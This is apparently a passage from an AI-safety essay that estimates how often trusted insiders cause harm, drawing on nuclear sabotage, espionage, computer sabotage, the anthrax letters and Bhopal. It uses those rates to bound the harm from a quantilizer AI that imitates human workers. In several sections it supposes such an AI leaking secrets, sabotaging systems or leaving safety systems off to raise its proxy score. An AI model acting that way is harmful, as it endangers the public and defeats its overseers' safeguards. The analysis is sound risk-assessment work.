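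Rodney Wilkinson bombed the Koeberg nuclear power station near Cape Town in December 1982. He stayed anonymous for 13 years, until *How we blew up Koeberg (… and escaped on a bicycle)* (Beresford, 1995) named him. According to *Nuclear terrorism in Africa* (van Wyk, 2015), he had worked on the building site as a draughtsman for one of the contractors. A background check would have revealed that he opposed nuclear power and had deserted from the army, but nobody did one. He stole the building plans and took them to the African National Congress (ANC), the banned movement then fighting South Africa's white minority government. The ANC asked him to carry out the attack himself. Four mines went off over about 24 hours, causing up to 500 million rand of damage and delaying the plant by about 18 months. Wilkinson received an amnesty in 1999.

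In May 1979 inspectors at the Surry plant in Virginia found that someone had poured a caustic substance over 62 of 64 new fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that go into a reactor. The fuel was in a locked and alarmed building, and the company gave access cards only to people who had passed a background screening, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Information Notice No. 79-12, Attempted Damage to New Fuel Assemblies* (1979). A month later two employees training as reactor operators held a press conference and said they had done it to expose safety problems. The NRC refuted most of their claims, according to the Texas Observer (1981).

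A jury convicted both men that October and set their punishment at two years in prison, the legal minimum. The judge had thrown out several other charges, including breaking and entering, mainly because the company had authorised both men to enter the plant's vital areas unescorted (NRC, *Information Notice No. 79-12A, Attempted Damage to New Fuel Assemblies*, 1979).

### From damage to disaster

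None of these acts released radioactivity, but at Koeberg and Surry there was very little to release. The fuel at both plants was new, and new uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive because the dangerous substances build up once a reactor runs. Koeberg had not yet started, and its fuel was stored beyond the reach of the bombs. NZPA-Reuter's *F.B.I. suspects attempt to sabotage N-plant* reports that the company's first impression was that the fuel at Surry had suffered little or no damage. Only Doel 4 was running. The damage there was in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and the automatic shutdown worked. Industrial Info Resources reports that the incident rated level 1 on the international scale for nuclear events, which runs up to 7.

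Where we know the saboteurs' aims, they were also limited. Wilkinson set his fuses for a day when the site would be deserted, and the Surry trainees wanted publicity. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), a review by two nuclear security specialists of cases from many industries, judges that many acts of nuclear sabotage were meant as messages to management. So we can infer little from the absence of a disaster about what would happen if a skilled insider wanted to cause one.

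Such a person would face several barriers. Colleagues might notice and intervene. Automatic systems shut the reactor down when something goes wrong, and cooling systems with their own emergency power keep the fuel under water. A containment building holds back most of what escapes from the core. These barriers exist mainly to stop accidents, but Bunn and Sagan point out that largely the same steps limit severe accidents and severe sabotage.

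But engineers usually expect the barriers to fail separately, whereas an insider may choose to attack two at once. One of the planners of the Koeberg attack told the Center for Public Integrity that it succeeded partly because Wilkinson knew the site's weak points and security procedures in detail. Bunn and Sagan also describe an apparent case of insider sabotage in 2012 at the San Onofre plant in California, which was shut down at the time. The sabotage would have made an emergency generator fail if the plant had needed it.

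An NRC study that Bunn and Sagan cite identified 32 possibly deliberate damaging acts at 24 US reactors and construction sites from 1974 to 1980, most of them attributed to insiders. If there were 200 reactors and construction sites throughout those seven years, which is a generously high estimate, the rate was 32 acts in 1,400 site-years, or about 2.3 per 100. At that rate, 440 reactors, roughly the number in the world today, would have about ten such acts a year.

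The rate may have fallen since. The NRC's *Safeguards Summary Event List (SSEL)* for 2000, when the United States had 103 working power reactors, contains no cases of radiological sabotage, which it defines as a deliberate act that could endanger the public through radiation. The only case in its tampering category was at a fuel factory in Missouri, where the NRC suspected an employee angry about the plant's closure. The list also includes a case from press reports in which an insider at Sellafield in Britain cut the cables of six robots that handled highly radioactive waste, apparently over a new pay package.

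Counting reactor-years directly gives a tighter upper limit on the catastrophe rate than multiplying the rate of damaging acts by the share of them that lead to a major release. None of the 32 acts led to a release, so by the rule of three the 95% upper limit on that share is about 9%. Multiplying this by 2.3 damaging acts per 100 site-years gives a limit of about 2 catastrophes per 1,000 site-years. Many of the 32 acts could not have caused a release, some because they took place at sites that were still being built.

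### What 20,000 reactor-years can rule out

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Two accidents in that time, Chernobyl and Fukushima, released very large amounts of radioactivity, and investigators attributed neither to sabotage. With no major releases caused deliberately by insiders, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on their rate at 3 / 20,000, or 1.5 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Across 440 reactors, that is up to 0.066 releases a year, or one every 15 years. If 500 people at each reactor have enough access to cause such a release, the limit per person is 3 in ten million a year.

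Suppose a quantilizer did the insiders' work at all 440 reactors. The upper limit would rise to 0.66 releases a year with q = 0.1, and to 6.6 with q = 0.01. These are the highest rates consistent with the clean record at the usual level of confidence, and the true rates may be thousands of times lower. The table shows how wide a range of rates is consistent with the record.

| Assumed true rate per reactor-year | Chance of no releases in 20,000 reactor-years | Releases a year if the AI imitates people (q = 1) | Upper limit at q = 0.1 | Upper limit at q = 0.01 |
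|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.066 | 0.66 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 82% | 0.0044 | 0.044 | 0.44 |
| 1 in a million | 98% | 0.00044 | 0.0044 | 0.044 |

A clean record is very likely under either of the lower two rates, one in a million and one in 100,000, so it is almost no evidence for one over the other. But if the world would accept one such release in a hundred years, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would meet that limit at one in a million and exceed it at one in 100,000.

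A clean record alone could show that q = 0.1 meets this limit only if today's reactors ran for 3,000 years without an insider causing a release. Another 45 years without one would only halve the present upper limit. If a single past accident turned out to have been deliberate, the upper end of the Poisson interval would rise to 2.8 in 10,000, nearly double the present upper limit.

A designer could reasonably believe that the true rate is far below the upper limit, because the barriers are strong and few people want to poison the region they live in. But the designer would have to defend that belief on engineering and psychological grounds, because the clean record adds little support for it.

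The risk also depends on which parts of the plant the AI runs. Suppose that people deliberately damage a reactor in 2 of every 100 reactor-years, and that one such act in 1,000 gets past every barrier and causes a release. Releases then happen at a rate of 2 per 100,000 reactor-years. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise that rate as much as tenfold, to 2 per 10,000, if the barriers worked as well as before. But if one of the barriers was a human check and the AI took over that decision too, the two tenfold increases could multiply, as they could over the steps of a deliberate air crash, and the rate could reach 2 per 1,000.

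### Screening, continuous review and the two-person rule

The people behind the clean record are not a random sample of the population. Plants in many countries check workers' backgrounds before giving them access and expect colleagues to report worrying behaviour afterwards. The US military goes further with people who handle nuclear weapons. Under its Personnel Reliability Program, officials review candidates' medical and service records before certifying them, and commanders and doctors then watch for problems such as drug use, heavy drinking or emotional instability. They can suspend someone's access at once and remove the person permanently if the problem is serious.

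In the 1970s and 1980s, the programme removed roughly 3% to 5% of its certified people a year. That is a large share of a group that had already passed the first screening, and it shows that people who are fit at the start may not stay fit. But the removal rate is weak evidence about sabotage. Almost all of those removed would presumably never have harmed anyone, and nobody can observe what they would have done had they stayed. The screening was very valuable if even one in 10,000 of them would have caused a catastrophe, but the removal rate would be the same if none of them would have.

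Background checks have an uneven record at civilian plants. Koeberg's contractor hired Wilkinson without one, while both Surry trainees had access that required one. Bunn and Sagan describe Sharif Mobley, who worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 with unescorted access, though not to their vital areas. He told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came, and apparently none of them reported it. Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

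The two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present for a sensitive task, each able to recognise and stop a wrong act by the other. If each worker would do harm on one occasion in 100,000, and their intentions were unrelated, both would do so on the same occasion only once in ten billion. Airlines that keep two people in the cockpit rely on the same idea.

In practice, people's intentions are often related. The Surry trainees acted as a pair, and about 10% of the insider crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite were conspiracies. If a two-person rule had stopped every lone offender in that database and no conspirators, it would have cut the number of crimes tenfold, which is useful but far less than the 100,000-fold cut in the calculation. Some lone offenders would also have looked for a partner.

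Coercion can also defeat the two-person rule. In 2004 robbers stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. They held both managers' families hostage to force the men to help. A second copy of the same AI would be a poor substitute for the second person, because a flaw in the proxy score that leads one copy to favour a harmful action would also lead the other to approve it.

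### Why organisations miss insiders

Bunn and Sagan drew ten lessons from cases in intelligence, banking, gambling and other fields, most of them about false assumptions. The first lesson is not to assume that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations. In 1984, after Indira Gandhi had ordered an assault on Sikh separatists, her security staff prepared for an attack from outside, but two of her Sikh bodyguards killed her. Officials had suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, and she had refused for political reasons.

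Managers also assume that somebody will act on an obvious warning. Nidal Hasan, the US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, had defended suicide bombing to colleagues for years, yet all his official evaluations were positive. Removing him would have taken a lot of work, and he was about to transfer to another base anyway. The Army has a slang term, "packaged for export", for giving a poor performer good reviews so that another command will take him.

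Nuclear sites have had similar trouble with warnings. When tampering was discovered in vital areas of the St. Lucie plant in Florida in 1996, there was no procedure for judging whether an event was malicious or how serious it was, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 96-71* (1996). At the Y-12 weapons complex in Tennessee, guards were so used to false alarms that in 2012 three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through four fences and reached the wall of a building storing weapons-grade uranium.

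Much of Bunn and Sagan's advice is sound, but it doesn't show how common dangerous insiders are, because they chose cases in which something had gone wrong. They cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the insiders had caused concern among supervisors or colleagues beforehand. To identify saboteurs this way, we would also need to know how many harmless employees cause concern. If one worker in 20 causes concern in a given year and one in 100,000 is a saboteur, about 5,000 workers will cause concern for every saboteur.

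Nuclear operators routinely share the details of safety incidents through international bodies, but Bunn and Sagan criticise the industry for having nothing comparable for security incidents. A major radioactive release would be very hard to hide, but foiled plots and minor sabotage are easier to keep quiet, so the public count of damaging acts, and any harm rate based on it, is probably too low.

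### Whether the rate would carry over to an AI

The upper limit of 1.5 in 10,000 applies to workers who have mostly been screened by their employers, work alongside colleagues and can expect prison if caught. As with pilots, the limit may not hold for an AI that copies these workers but operates without those safeguards, for instance alone at night and in control of systems that no single employee controls.

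We can only guess how much difference the safeguards make. If screening and monitoring prevent 9 in 10 catastrophes, the upper limit for workers without these safeguards is 1.5 in 1,000 per reactor-year, and an AI that exactly imitated such workers at 440 reactors could cause up to 0.66 releases a year. If the safeguards prevent 99 in 100, it could cause up to 6.6 a year, the same upper limit as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that keeps all the safeguards.

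Some human motives for sabotage might not apply to an AI, which has no salary to lose. In the computer sabotage study, 92% of cases followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute, and the suspected motives at Sellafield and the Missouri fuel factory were also grievances. But an AI that samples from human behaviour also samples from the behaviour of people with grievances, unless its designers can identify those people in the training data and leave them out. Bunn and Sagan say nobody knows how much disgruntlement adds to the chance that an insider will sabotage a nuclear plant, so designers can't subtract its effect from the rate of sabotage.

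## Spies, saboteurs and other trusted staff

Any harm rate based on known spies is too low because it leaves out those who were never discovered. Even so, the United States has published enough about the spies it has discovered, and about the people it trusts with secrets, to allow a rough estimate of the rate per person-year.

### Known spies among people with clearances

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes 209 people who committed espionage or related offences. The report comes from a research centre that the Defense Department founded after the 1985 arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had been betraying secrets for 20 years. According to Herbig's figures, 138 people held a security clearance (the government's permission to see classified information) when they began. Another 62 had no clearance, though about a third of them worked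 through an accomplice who had access. The status of the other nine is unknown.

To turn the 138 into a rate, we need the number of people who held clearances over those 69 years. No full count existed until 2010, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) article *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*, and the earlier estimates disagree. In June 1985 testimony, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, put the number at about 4.3 million that March, excluding CIA and National Security Agency staff. But GAO's *Information Security* (1989) gives 3.2 million for the end of 1987 and says this was about 13% lower than in 1985, which implies a 1985 figure of only 3.7 million. The total peaked at 5.1 million in 2013 and fell to 4.2 million in 2015, according to FAS's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*.

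If the average was 4 million, the record covers 276 million person-years, and the 138 known spies amount to 0.5 per million person-years. The rate would be 0.6 if the average was 3.2 million and 0.4 if it was 5.1 million. Chance adds little uncertainty, since the 95% Poisson interval for a count of 138 runs from about 116 to 163.

Definitions make a bigger difference. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, counts 4.24 million people as eligible for a clearance, but only 2.95 million of them had access to secrets. Counting only those with access would raise the rate by over 40%. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) uses a wider group of 5.4 million, which includes people eligible for sensitive posts. The number of spies depends just as much on the definition. The Cato Institute, a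 think tank, identified 1,485, about seven times Herbig's total, partly because it included cases in which the US government was not the target.

The rate also varied widely by period and clearance level. Fifty of the 138 spies began in the 1980s, or about 1.25 per million person-years, roughly three times the rate before or since. Herbig links the surge to young enlisted men who volunteered to spy for money and usually failed. Since 1990, 26 of the 37 spies with clearances have held the highest level, Top Secret, although only about a third of cleared people had it in 2019. If that share was typical of the whole period, the rate was 0.7 per million person-years for people with Top Secret clearances and 0.15 for other cleared people. Investigators may watch people with Top Secret clearances more closely, but a designer whose AI would replace the people with the most dangerous access should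 use the higher figure.

### How long spies stay hidden

Ana Montes spied for Cuba for 17 years while rising to become the top official on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to Herbig, Marta Velazquez, a fellow student who already worked for the Cubans, recruited her in the mid-1980s. The two women travelled to Cuba on false passports for training, which included practice at lie-detector tests. The FBI arrested Montes ten days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, partly because it feared she would pass on American plans for a response.

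Velazquez stayed hidden even longer, for 19 years after Cuba recruited her, until the FBI learned of her in 2002 by questioning Montes. The government made the Velazquez case public only in 2013. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for 30 years before their arrest in 2009. A count in 2000 of known spies would have missed all four.

Of the spies who began before 1980, 37% spied for five years or more, compared with 18% of those who began in 1990 or later. Herbig finds this decline heartening, but part of it comes from the way the list was compiled. The list ends in 2015, so it could not include a spy who began in 2005 and escaped notice for 15 years, whereas investigators had 40 years to catch someone who began in 1975.

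If investigators eventually catch a share d of all spies, the true rate of spying is the observed rate divided by d. The table applies this to an AI that does 4 million person-years of security-cleared work a year, about as much as all Americans with clearances do.

| Share of spies caught | New spies per million person-years | New spies a year if the AI imitates people (q = 1) | Upper limit at q = 0.1 | Upper limit at q = 0.01 |
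|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Half | 1 | 4 | 40 | 400 |
| One in ten | 5 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |

Herbig has no doubt that some spies remain undiscovered, but nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The share caught is probably smaller for the most damaging spies, since skill helps a spy both to do harm and to hide it. Investigators stopped 54 of the 209 before they had passed on anything, so the list includes many unskilled beginners.

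Most espionage also falls short of a catastrophe. In *The Psychology of Espionage*, Wilder (2017) quotes Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, as saying that a little espionage "doesn't amount to a hill of beans". Hanssen understated the harm, and Wilder also quotes another spy's shock when the KGB rounded up the agents he had named. But few spies cause as much harm at once as someone who destroys a full airliner.

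Suppose one spy in 100 causes a catastrophic loss. If investigators catch every spy, an AI that imitated the whole cleared workforce would cause 0.02 such losses a year, and if they catch only one in ten, it would cause 0.2. With a limit of one catastrophe in ten years, q could be as low as 0.2 in the first case, but in the second even exact imitation would exceed the limit.

### Employees who wreck computer systems

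Computer sabotage is easier to notice than spying, because something stops working. Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005) provide the most detailed early evidence in *Insider Threat Study*, a joint project of the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. They examined 49 cases from 1996 to 2002, drawn from news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and left out insiders who mainly wanted money or information.

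In one case, a defence manufacturer reduced the role of the administrator who had built its network. He moved the software that ran the factory onto a single server, bullied a colleague into giving him the only backup tapes, and planted a hidden program. After the company dismissed him, the program deleted the last copy of the software. The damage exceeded 10 million dollars, and about 80 people lost their jobs.

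Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of the cases, and losing a job triggered about half of them. Most of the saboteurs (59%) had already left the organisation when they struck, and some could still get in because nobody had closed their accounts. The risk is therefore concentrated in a short period. If 2% of employees lose their jobs in a year and commit half of the sabotage, they are about 50 times as likely as their colleagues to commit it.

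Davis Lu, a software developer in Ohio, lost some of his responsibilities in a reorganisation in 2018. According to the US Justice Department, he then planted code that would lock out all users if his employer disabled his account. The code took effect the day he lost his job in 2019, and thousands of employees around the world could not log in. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and that August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

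These cases cannot be used to estimate how often trusted staff cause catastrophes. None of the 49 organisations was in the energy, water, transport or chemical industries, where sabotage could kill many people. The sample is also biased towards cases that victims reported. The victims notified the police in 96% of the cases, and Keeney and colleagues note that other organisations may keep quiet for fear of bad publicity.

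The choice of cases can even affect how easy it seems to spot saboteurs. In the full sample, 80% had behaved in a way that worried somebody beforehand. Bunn and Sagan cite 97% in their review of insider threats, but that figure appears to come from a later analysis of 30 of these cases, which the researchers chose because the files contained enough information. Files are likely to be fuller when colleagues had noticed something.

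About 42 of the 49 saboteurs had technical jobs. If 3 million Americans held such jobs during those seven years, the rate of known sabotage of any size was 2 per million person-years, four times the rate for known spies. The true rate must be higher, perhaps by a large factor, because the researchers did not find every case.

Surveys of companies may avoid this problem, but they have others. Keeney and colleagues describe a 2004 survey of 500 security and law enforcement executives, run by the Secret Service, CERT and a trade magazine. Among those who could tell where attacks had come from, 29% reported at least one known or suspected attack by an insider in the previous year. This figure can't be converted into a rate per person without the number of employees. It would mean about 3 attacks per 1,000 person-years if the typical organisation had 100 employees, and about 3 per 100,000 if it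 had 10,000.

Security companies publish similar surveys of how common insider incidents are, and they have a commercial interest in the results. Firms choose whether to respond, and those with a recent incident may be more willing. Many of these surveys count employees who lose a laptop or click on a fraudulent link together with those who want to do harm. Combining them is unhelpful even if both are dangerous, because carelessness and malice probably need different exposure units.

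### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, and that he had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010.

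A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the FBI's laboratory work in 2011. It found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the FBI's claim that the spores came from a flask that Ivins was responsible for, but that the science alone could not prove it. The committee did not judge whether he was guilty, and the FBI's case also rested on other evidence, such as his unusual late hours in the laboratory.

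Five deaths are not a catastrophe on the scale of an airliner crash. The sender told some recipients to take penicillin, which suggests the aim was not to kill as many people as possible. But anyone who can produce a fine powder of anthrax spores could release it in a crowded building instead of posting it. If the FBI is right, one trusted scientist had the means to cause mass death.

Suppose that 10,000 people worked with such pathogens in each of the past 50 years, or 500,000 person-years in total. One attack in that time is a rate of 2 per million person-years, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 11. If Ivins was innocent and the sender was an outsider, the count is zero and the upper limit falls by less than half, to 6 per million by the rule of three. At 2 per million, a quantilizer that did 10,000 person-years of this work annually with q = 0.1 could cause an attack as often as every five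 years on average. Only some of these attacks would kill large numbers of people, but one case is too few to estimate what share.

### Rare people and rare moments

All of these rates are per person-year, whereas a quantilizer may choose one action at a time. If an employee with a clearance takes 10,000 significant actions a year, 0.5 new spies per million person-years is one per 20 billion actions. But this conversion treats betrayal as a rare lapse to which every employee is equally prone. Cuban intelligence had told Kendall Myers to look for a job with access to secrets, and he passed them on for decades. Most of his colleagues would never have done so.

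Suppose each spy is active for five years on average. The known rate then implies that about 2.5 people per million are spies at any given time. If a spy leaks a secret in one action out of 100 and nobody else ever does, then one action in 40 million across the whole workforce is a leak.

An AI that imitates these people well will also imitate their consistency. It is very unlikely to leak a first time. But once it has, its record looks like a spy's, and an accurate prediction of what someone with that record does next gives a 1 in 100 chance of another leak, which is 400,000 times the average rate.

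The average is therefore badly wrong about any plan that takes several steps. If a disaster requires three leaks in a row and each is an independent lapse, its probability is (1/40,000,000)³, or about 1.6 × 10⁻²³. If leaks come only from spies, it is the chance of imitating a spy multiplied by the chance that a spy leaks three times running:

0.0000025 × (1/100)³ = 2.5 × 10⁻¹².

The second figure is about 160 billion times the first, although the average number of leaks per action is the same.

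Selection makes the difference larger, as it could over the steps of a deliberate air crash. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does one person-year of work, choosing each action separately. Its chance of ever leaking rises from 2.5 in a million to at most 25 in a million. But after the first leak, it may leak in one action out of 10 instead of one in 100. The expected number of leaks can thus rise about a hundredfold, from 2.5 per 10,000 person-years to 2.5 per 100 person-years.

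The average is also a poor guide if the AI learns from a small group. Among 1,000 employees there is a 99.75% chance that none is a spy, in which case the base harm rate in this model is zero. If one is a spy, the share of spies is 1 in 1,000, or 400 times the average. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that picks one person's conduct to copy could then pick the spy up to one time in 10. The designers would not know whether their group included a spy.

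Most of the computer saboteurs were reacting to a particular event, but most had also worried somebody beforehand, and 62% had planned the attack. Many spies needed a prompt from outside. Foreign intelligence services, friends or relatives recruited 87 of the 207 spies whose start in espionage Herbig could classify. A recruiter who approaches an official takes a serious risk and may get only one attempt, whereas an outsider might try thousands of approaches on copies of the same AI. For this kind of harm, the number of approaches may be a better unit of exposure than person-years or actions.

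If a few people commit most of the harm, designers can delete a known spy's work from the training data, which they can't do with lapses that could come from anybody. But they can delete only the work of spies who have already been caught. Ana Montes, for example, would have counted as a trusted demonstrator until her arrest in September 2001. If investigators have caught half of all spies, deletion halves the harm rate, and if they have caught one in ten, the rate falls by only 10%.

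## Bhopal and the record of chemical plant accidents

The six deliberate airliner crashes on record killed between 24 and 217 people each, a narrow enough range that counting them gives a fair idea of the harm. Chemical accidents vary much more, from a release that injures one worker to the gas leak at Bhopal in central India, which killed thousands of people in December 1984. The quantilizer's bound multiplies expected harm, the sum of each event's probability times its size, so a designer needs to know the sizes of chemical accidents as well as their number.

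### How the plant lost its safeguards

Union Carbide India Limited, a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, made a pesticide at Bhopal from methyl isocyanate (MIC), a volatile and very toxic liquid. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) recounts that the plant was on land zoned for light industry and at first had approval only to mix pesticides from imported ingredients. Competition then led the company to make the MIC there too, a more dangerous process. By 1984 farmers had little money for pesticides, and the plant was running at a quarter of its capacity. In July the local managers received orders to close it and prepare it for sale.

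*Impressions of Bhopal* (Macleod, 2014) describes a cost-cutting programme in 1983, before the disaster, that sharply reduced staffing, maintenance and training. The pumps for moving methyl isocyanate were unreliable, so workers moved it with nitrogen pressure, which meant diverting nitrogen from the vents. Macleod links more than one possible cause of the disaster to this improvisation. Union Carbide had audited the plant's safety in 1982 but did not follow up the recommendations, and union leaders who raised safety concerns lost their jobs.

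By the night of 2 December, the main protections against a leak were missing or inadequate.

| Safeguard | Purpose | State that night |
|---|---|---|
| Filling limit | Keep each tank no more than half full | Tank E610 was at least 70% full |
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC cold, so that any reaction would be slow | Off for months |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | Probably off |
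| Flare | Burn escaping gas | Out of service because of a corroded pipe |
| Water spray | Contain a spill at ground level | Could not reach the top of the vent |

The safety systems were out of service for mostly ordinary reasons. Macleod's article attributes the loss of refrigeration to cost-cutting. JPT's *Bhopal*, an analysis by a former Union Carbide employee, reports that managers shut the system down as a safety measure because its pump seals leaked. Broughton writes that the scrubber had been off for three weeks. *Bhopal* cites conflicting reports about this, and argues that the scrubber probably would not have helped much because gas was flowing at four or five times the rate it could handle.

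At about 11 p.m. an operator noticed a small leak and rising pressure in tank E610, which held some 40 tonnes of MIC. About a tonne of water had got in and was reacting with the MIC. Staff decided to deal with the leak after a tea break. Around 1 a.m. a safety valve gave way, and the gas spread over the city while residents slept. The company told the civil authorities nothing for about two hours, according to JPT. The French Ministry for Sustainable Development (2014) notes that makeshift houses stood next to the plant, and that workers and their families lived in many of them. The operators on duty knew which way the wind was blowing and all survived. Macleod believes many residents might have been saved if they had known to put a wet cloth over the nose and mouth and to stay indoors or run across the wind.

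The JPT article suggests that different people may have disabled the safeguards at different times, each trusting the remaining safeguards to work, and that perhaps nobody knew they were all out of use. Such conduct is a serious problem for a quantilizer because it is common and scores well. Suppose one manager in ten would leave a given safeguard off to cut costs, and a disaster requires four such decisions, each independent of the others. People would make all four one time in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make any single decision up to ten times as often as people do. If its proxy score is profit and leaving a safeguard off always scores highest, it will leave off all four every time.

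### How many people died

The first official count was 2,259 deaths, and the state government later confirmed 3,787. Broughton puts the immediate deaths at about 3,800, but also cites estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. By October 2003 the authorities had awarded compensation to 15,310 survivors of those killed. Union Carbide's 1989 settlement with the Indian government, for $470 million, was based partly on a count of only 3,000 deaths.

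Estimates of the toll at Bhopal differ partly because they cover different periods. Many people also fled the city and never returned, so researchers could not follow their health. Nobody can now establish an exact number, and the highest credible figures are several times the official ones.

### Sabotage or neglect

Union Carbide blames a worker for the Bhopal leak. In March 1985 its chairman, Warren Anderson, avoided the word "sabotage", but company officials said that somebody might have deliberately pumped water into the tank, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*. Union Carbide later stated that the leak could only have been deliberate, citing an investigation it had commissioned from the consulting firm Arthur D. Little. In this account, a disgruntled employee replaced a pressure gauge on the tank with a water hose.

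The evidence for sabotage is circumstantial. Macleod lists a missing gauge, a hose left running, altered log sheets and reports of a commotion during the tea break. Everyone on shift disputes the story. JPT also makes an argument by elimination, citing calculations in *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents* (Kalelkar, 1988) which indicate that water from the plant's cleaning work could not have reached the tank because the pressure was too low.

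That cleaning work is the official explanation. India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research concluded that workers washed out a filter without first inserting a metal plate to seal off the pipe, and blamed the omission on Union Carbide's cuts to maintenance staff. The water would have had to climb 7 metres and travel about 150 metres through the pipes. Besides the low pressure, critics point out that valves on the route were closed and that investigators found the pipe dry when they drilled into it two months later. Macleod replies that nobody knows which valves were open, and that the hot reaction could have driven any water out.

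Macleod describes two further possibilities. Water and other contaminants may have seeped in over the six weeks that the tank stood unused, or a worker who meant to add nitrogen may have connected a water hose to the tank. Critics of the mix-up theory object that the pipes had labels and different colours, and that the nozzles were different sizes. Macleod points out that about 150,000 drivers a year in Britain put the wrong fuel in their cars despite similar precautions.

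Both main accounts come from parties to the lawsuits. Union Carbide had a strong reason to find a saboteur, and the Indian government was suing the company. According to Business Standard's *Don't blame us*, Union Carbide claims that the authorities know who the saboteur was and refused to pursue him because of their lawsuit. *Bhopal sabotage still considered possibility* reports that a year after the leak, the government's chief investigator told reporters that no one knew for certain what had happened. In 2010 an Indian court convicted eight former executives of the company's Indian subsidiary of causing death by negligence. There was no thorough independent inquiry at the time, so whether the leak was sabotage probably can't be settled.

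Sabotage would explain only how the reaction started. The JPT article, which accepts the sabotage theory, presumes that the saboteur wanted to spoil a batch of MIC. Macleod judges that working safety systems would have prevented the disaster or made it much less severe, however the water got in. Bhopal therefore counts as one catastrophe with or without a saboteur, and in both cases the managers' neglect is a large part of why it was so big.

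### How often plants have accidents

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires plants that handle dangerous chemicals to report serious accidental releases. The rule covers any release that caused deaths, injuries or significant property damage on the site, or known harm, evacuation or sheltering outside it (reproduced in J. J. Keller, 2022). EPA includes accidents that did harm only on the site because they indicate safety problems that could later harm people nearby.

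The American Chemistry Council, which represents the industry, used these reports to count 530 accidents at 258 chemical plants from 2004 to 2013. It calculated that most of the accidents happened at 6.8% of all plants. If these are the 99 plants that had more than one accident, there were about 1,460 plants, with 3.6 accidents a year per 100 plants, or one about every 27 years at the average plant.

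Accident rates vary widely between plants, however. Twenty-one plants had five or more accidents in the ten years, whereas chance alone would give fewer than one such plant if all were equally accident-prone. The worst had 18, about 50 times the average. Some of these plants may be larger, but a designer who trained an AI on the operators of one plant could still start from a base harm rate far above or below the industry's.

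Hardly any of these accidents would count as a catastrophe. *Chemical Substance Release* (2015), part of a draft assessment of risks to the United States, gives a best estimate of 1.6 chemical releases a year with five deaths each, or eight deaths a year. An accident that killed 3,787 people once every 470 years would add another eight deaths a year on average. By the rule of three, ruling out that frequency would take about 1,400 years without such an accident.

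### When a few events do most of the harm

In *Industrial Accidents*, Trujillo (2016) studied 85 industrial accidents worldwide between 1917 and 2011 that each killed at least 20 people. Half of them killed 40 or fewer, but the average death toll was 147. A few very large accidents pull the average far above the median, as is typical of a heavy-tailed distribution. Human height, by contrast, has a thin tail, because nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

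The accidents fit a power law, in which multiplying the size by ten always divides the frequency by the same number. With Trujillo's estimates, the share of these accidents that kill at least x people is

(20 / x)^0.931.

Each tenfold increase in size therefore makes an accident about 8.5 times rarer. The table applies this formula to 85 accidents in 94 years. For comparison, its last column uses a thin-tailed (exponential) distribution with the same number of accidents and average size.

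| Deaths in one accident | Heavy tail: one every | Heavy tail: deaths a year from accidents of this size | Thin tail: one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–200 | 1.3 years | 42 | 1.5 years |
| 200–2,000 | 11 years | 49 | 4.6 years |
| 2,000–20,000 | 91 years | 58 | 6.5 million years |
| 20,000–200,000 | 780 years | 68 | Effectively never |

With the heavy tail, the rarest accidents account for the most expected deaths, because deaths per accident rise faster than frequency falls. A 50-year record will more likely than not contain no accident with 2,000 or more deaths. It would then miss 58% of the expected deaths in the table, and a reader could not tell from the record alone that they were missing.

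If Trujillo's average includes Bhopal at the official toll of 3,787 deaths, that one event accounts for 30% of all the deaths in the 85 accidents. The next table leaves Bhopal out, then includes it at higher tolls. The last column shows the result if a quantilizer with q = 0.1 ran all the industry that the record covers.

| Bhopal's death toll | Bhopal's share of all deaths | Average deaths per accident | Deaths a year | Upper limit at q = 0.1 |
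|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | – | 104 | 93 | 930 |
| 3,787 | 30% | 147 | 133 | 1,330 |
| 10,000 | 53% | 220 | 199 | 1,990 |
| 20,000 | 70% | 338 | 305 | 3,050 |

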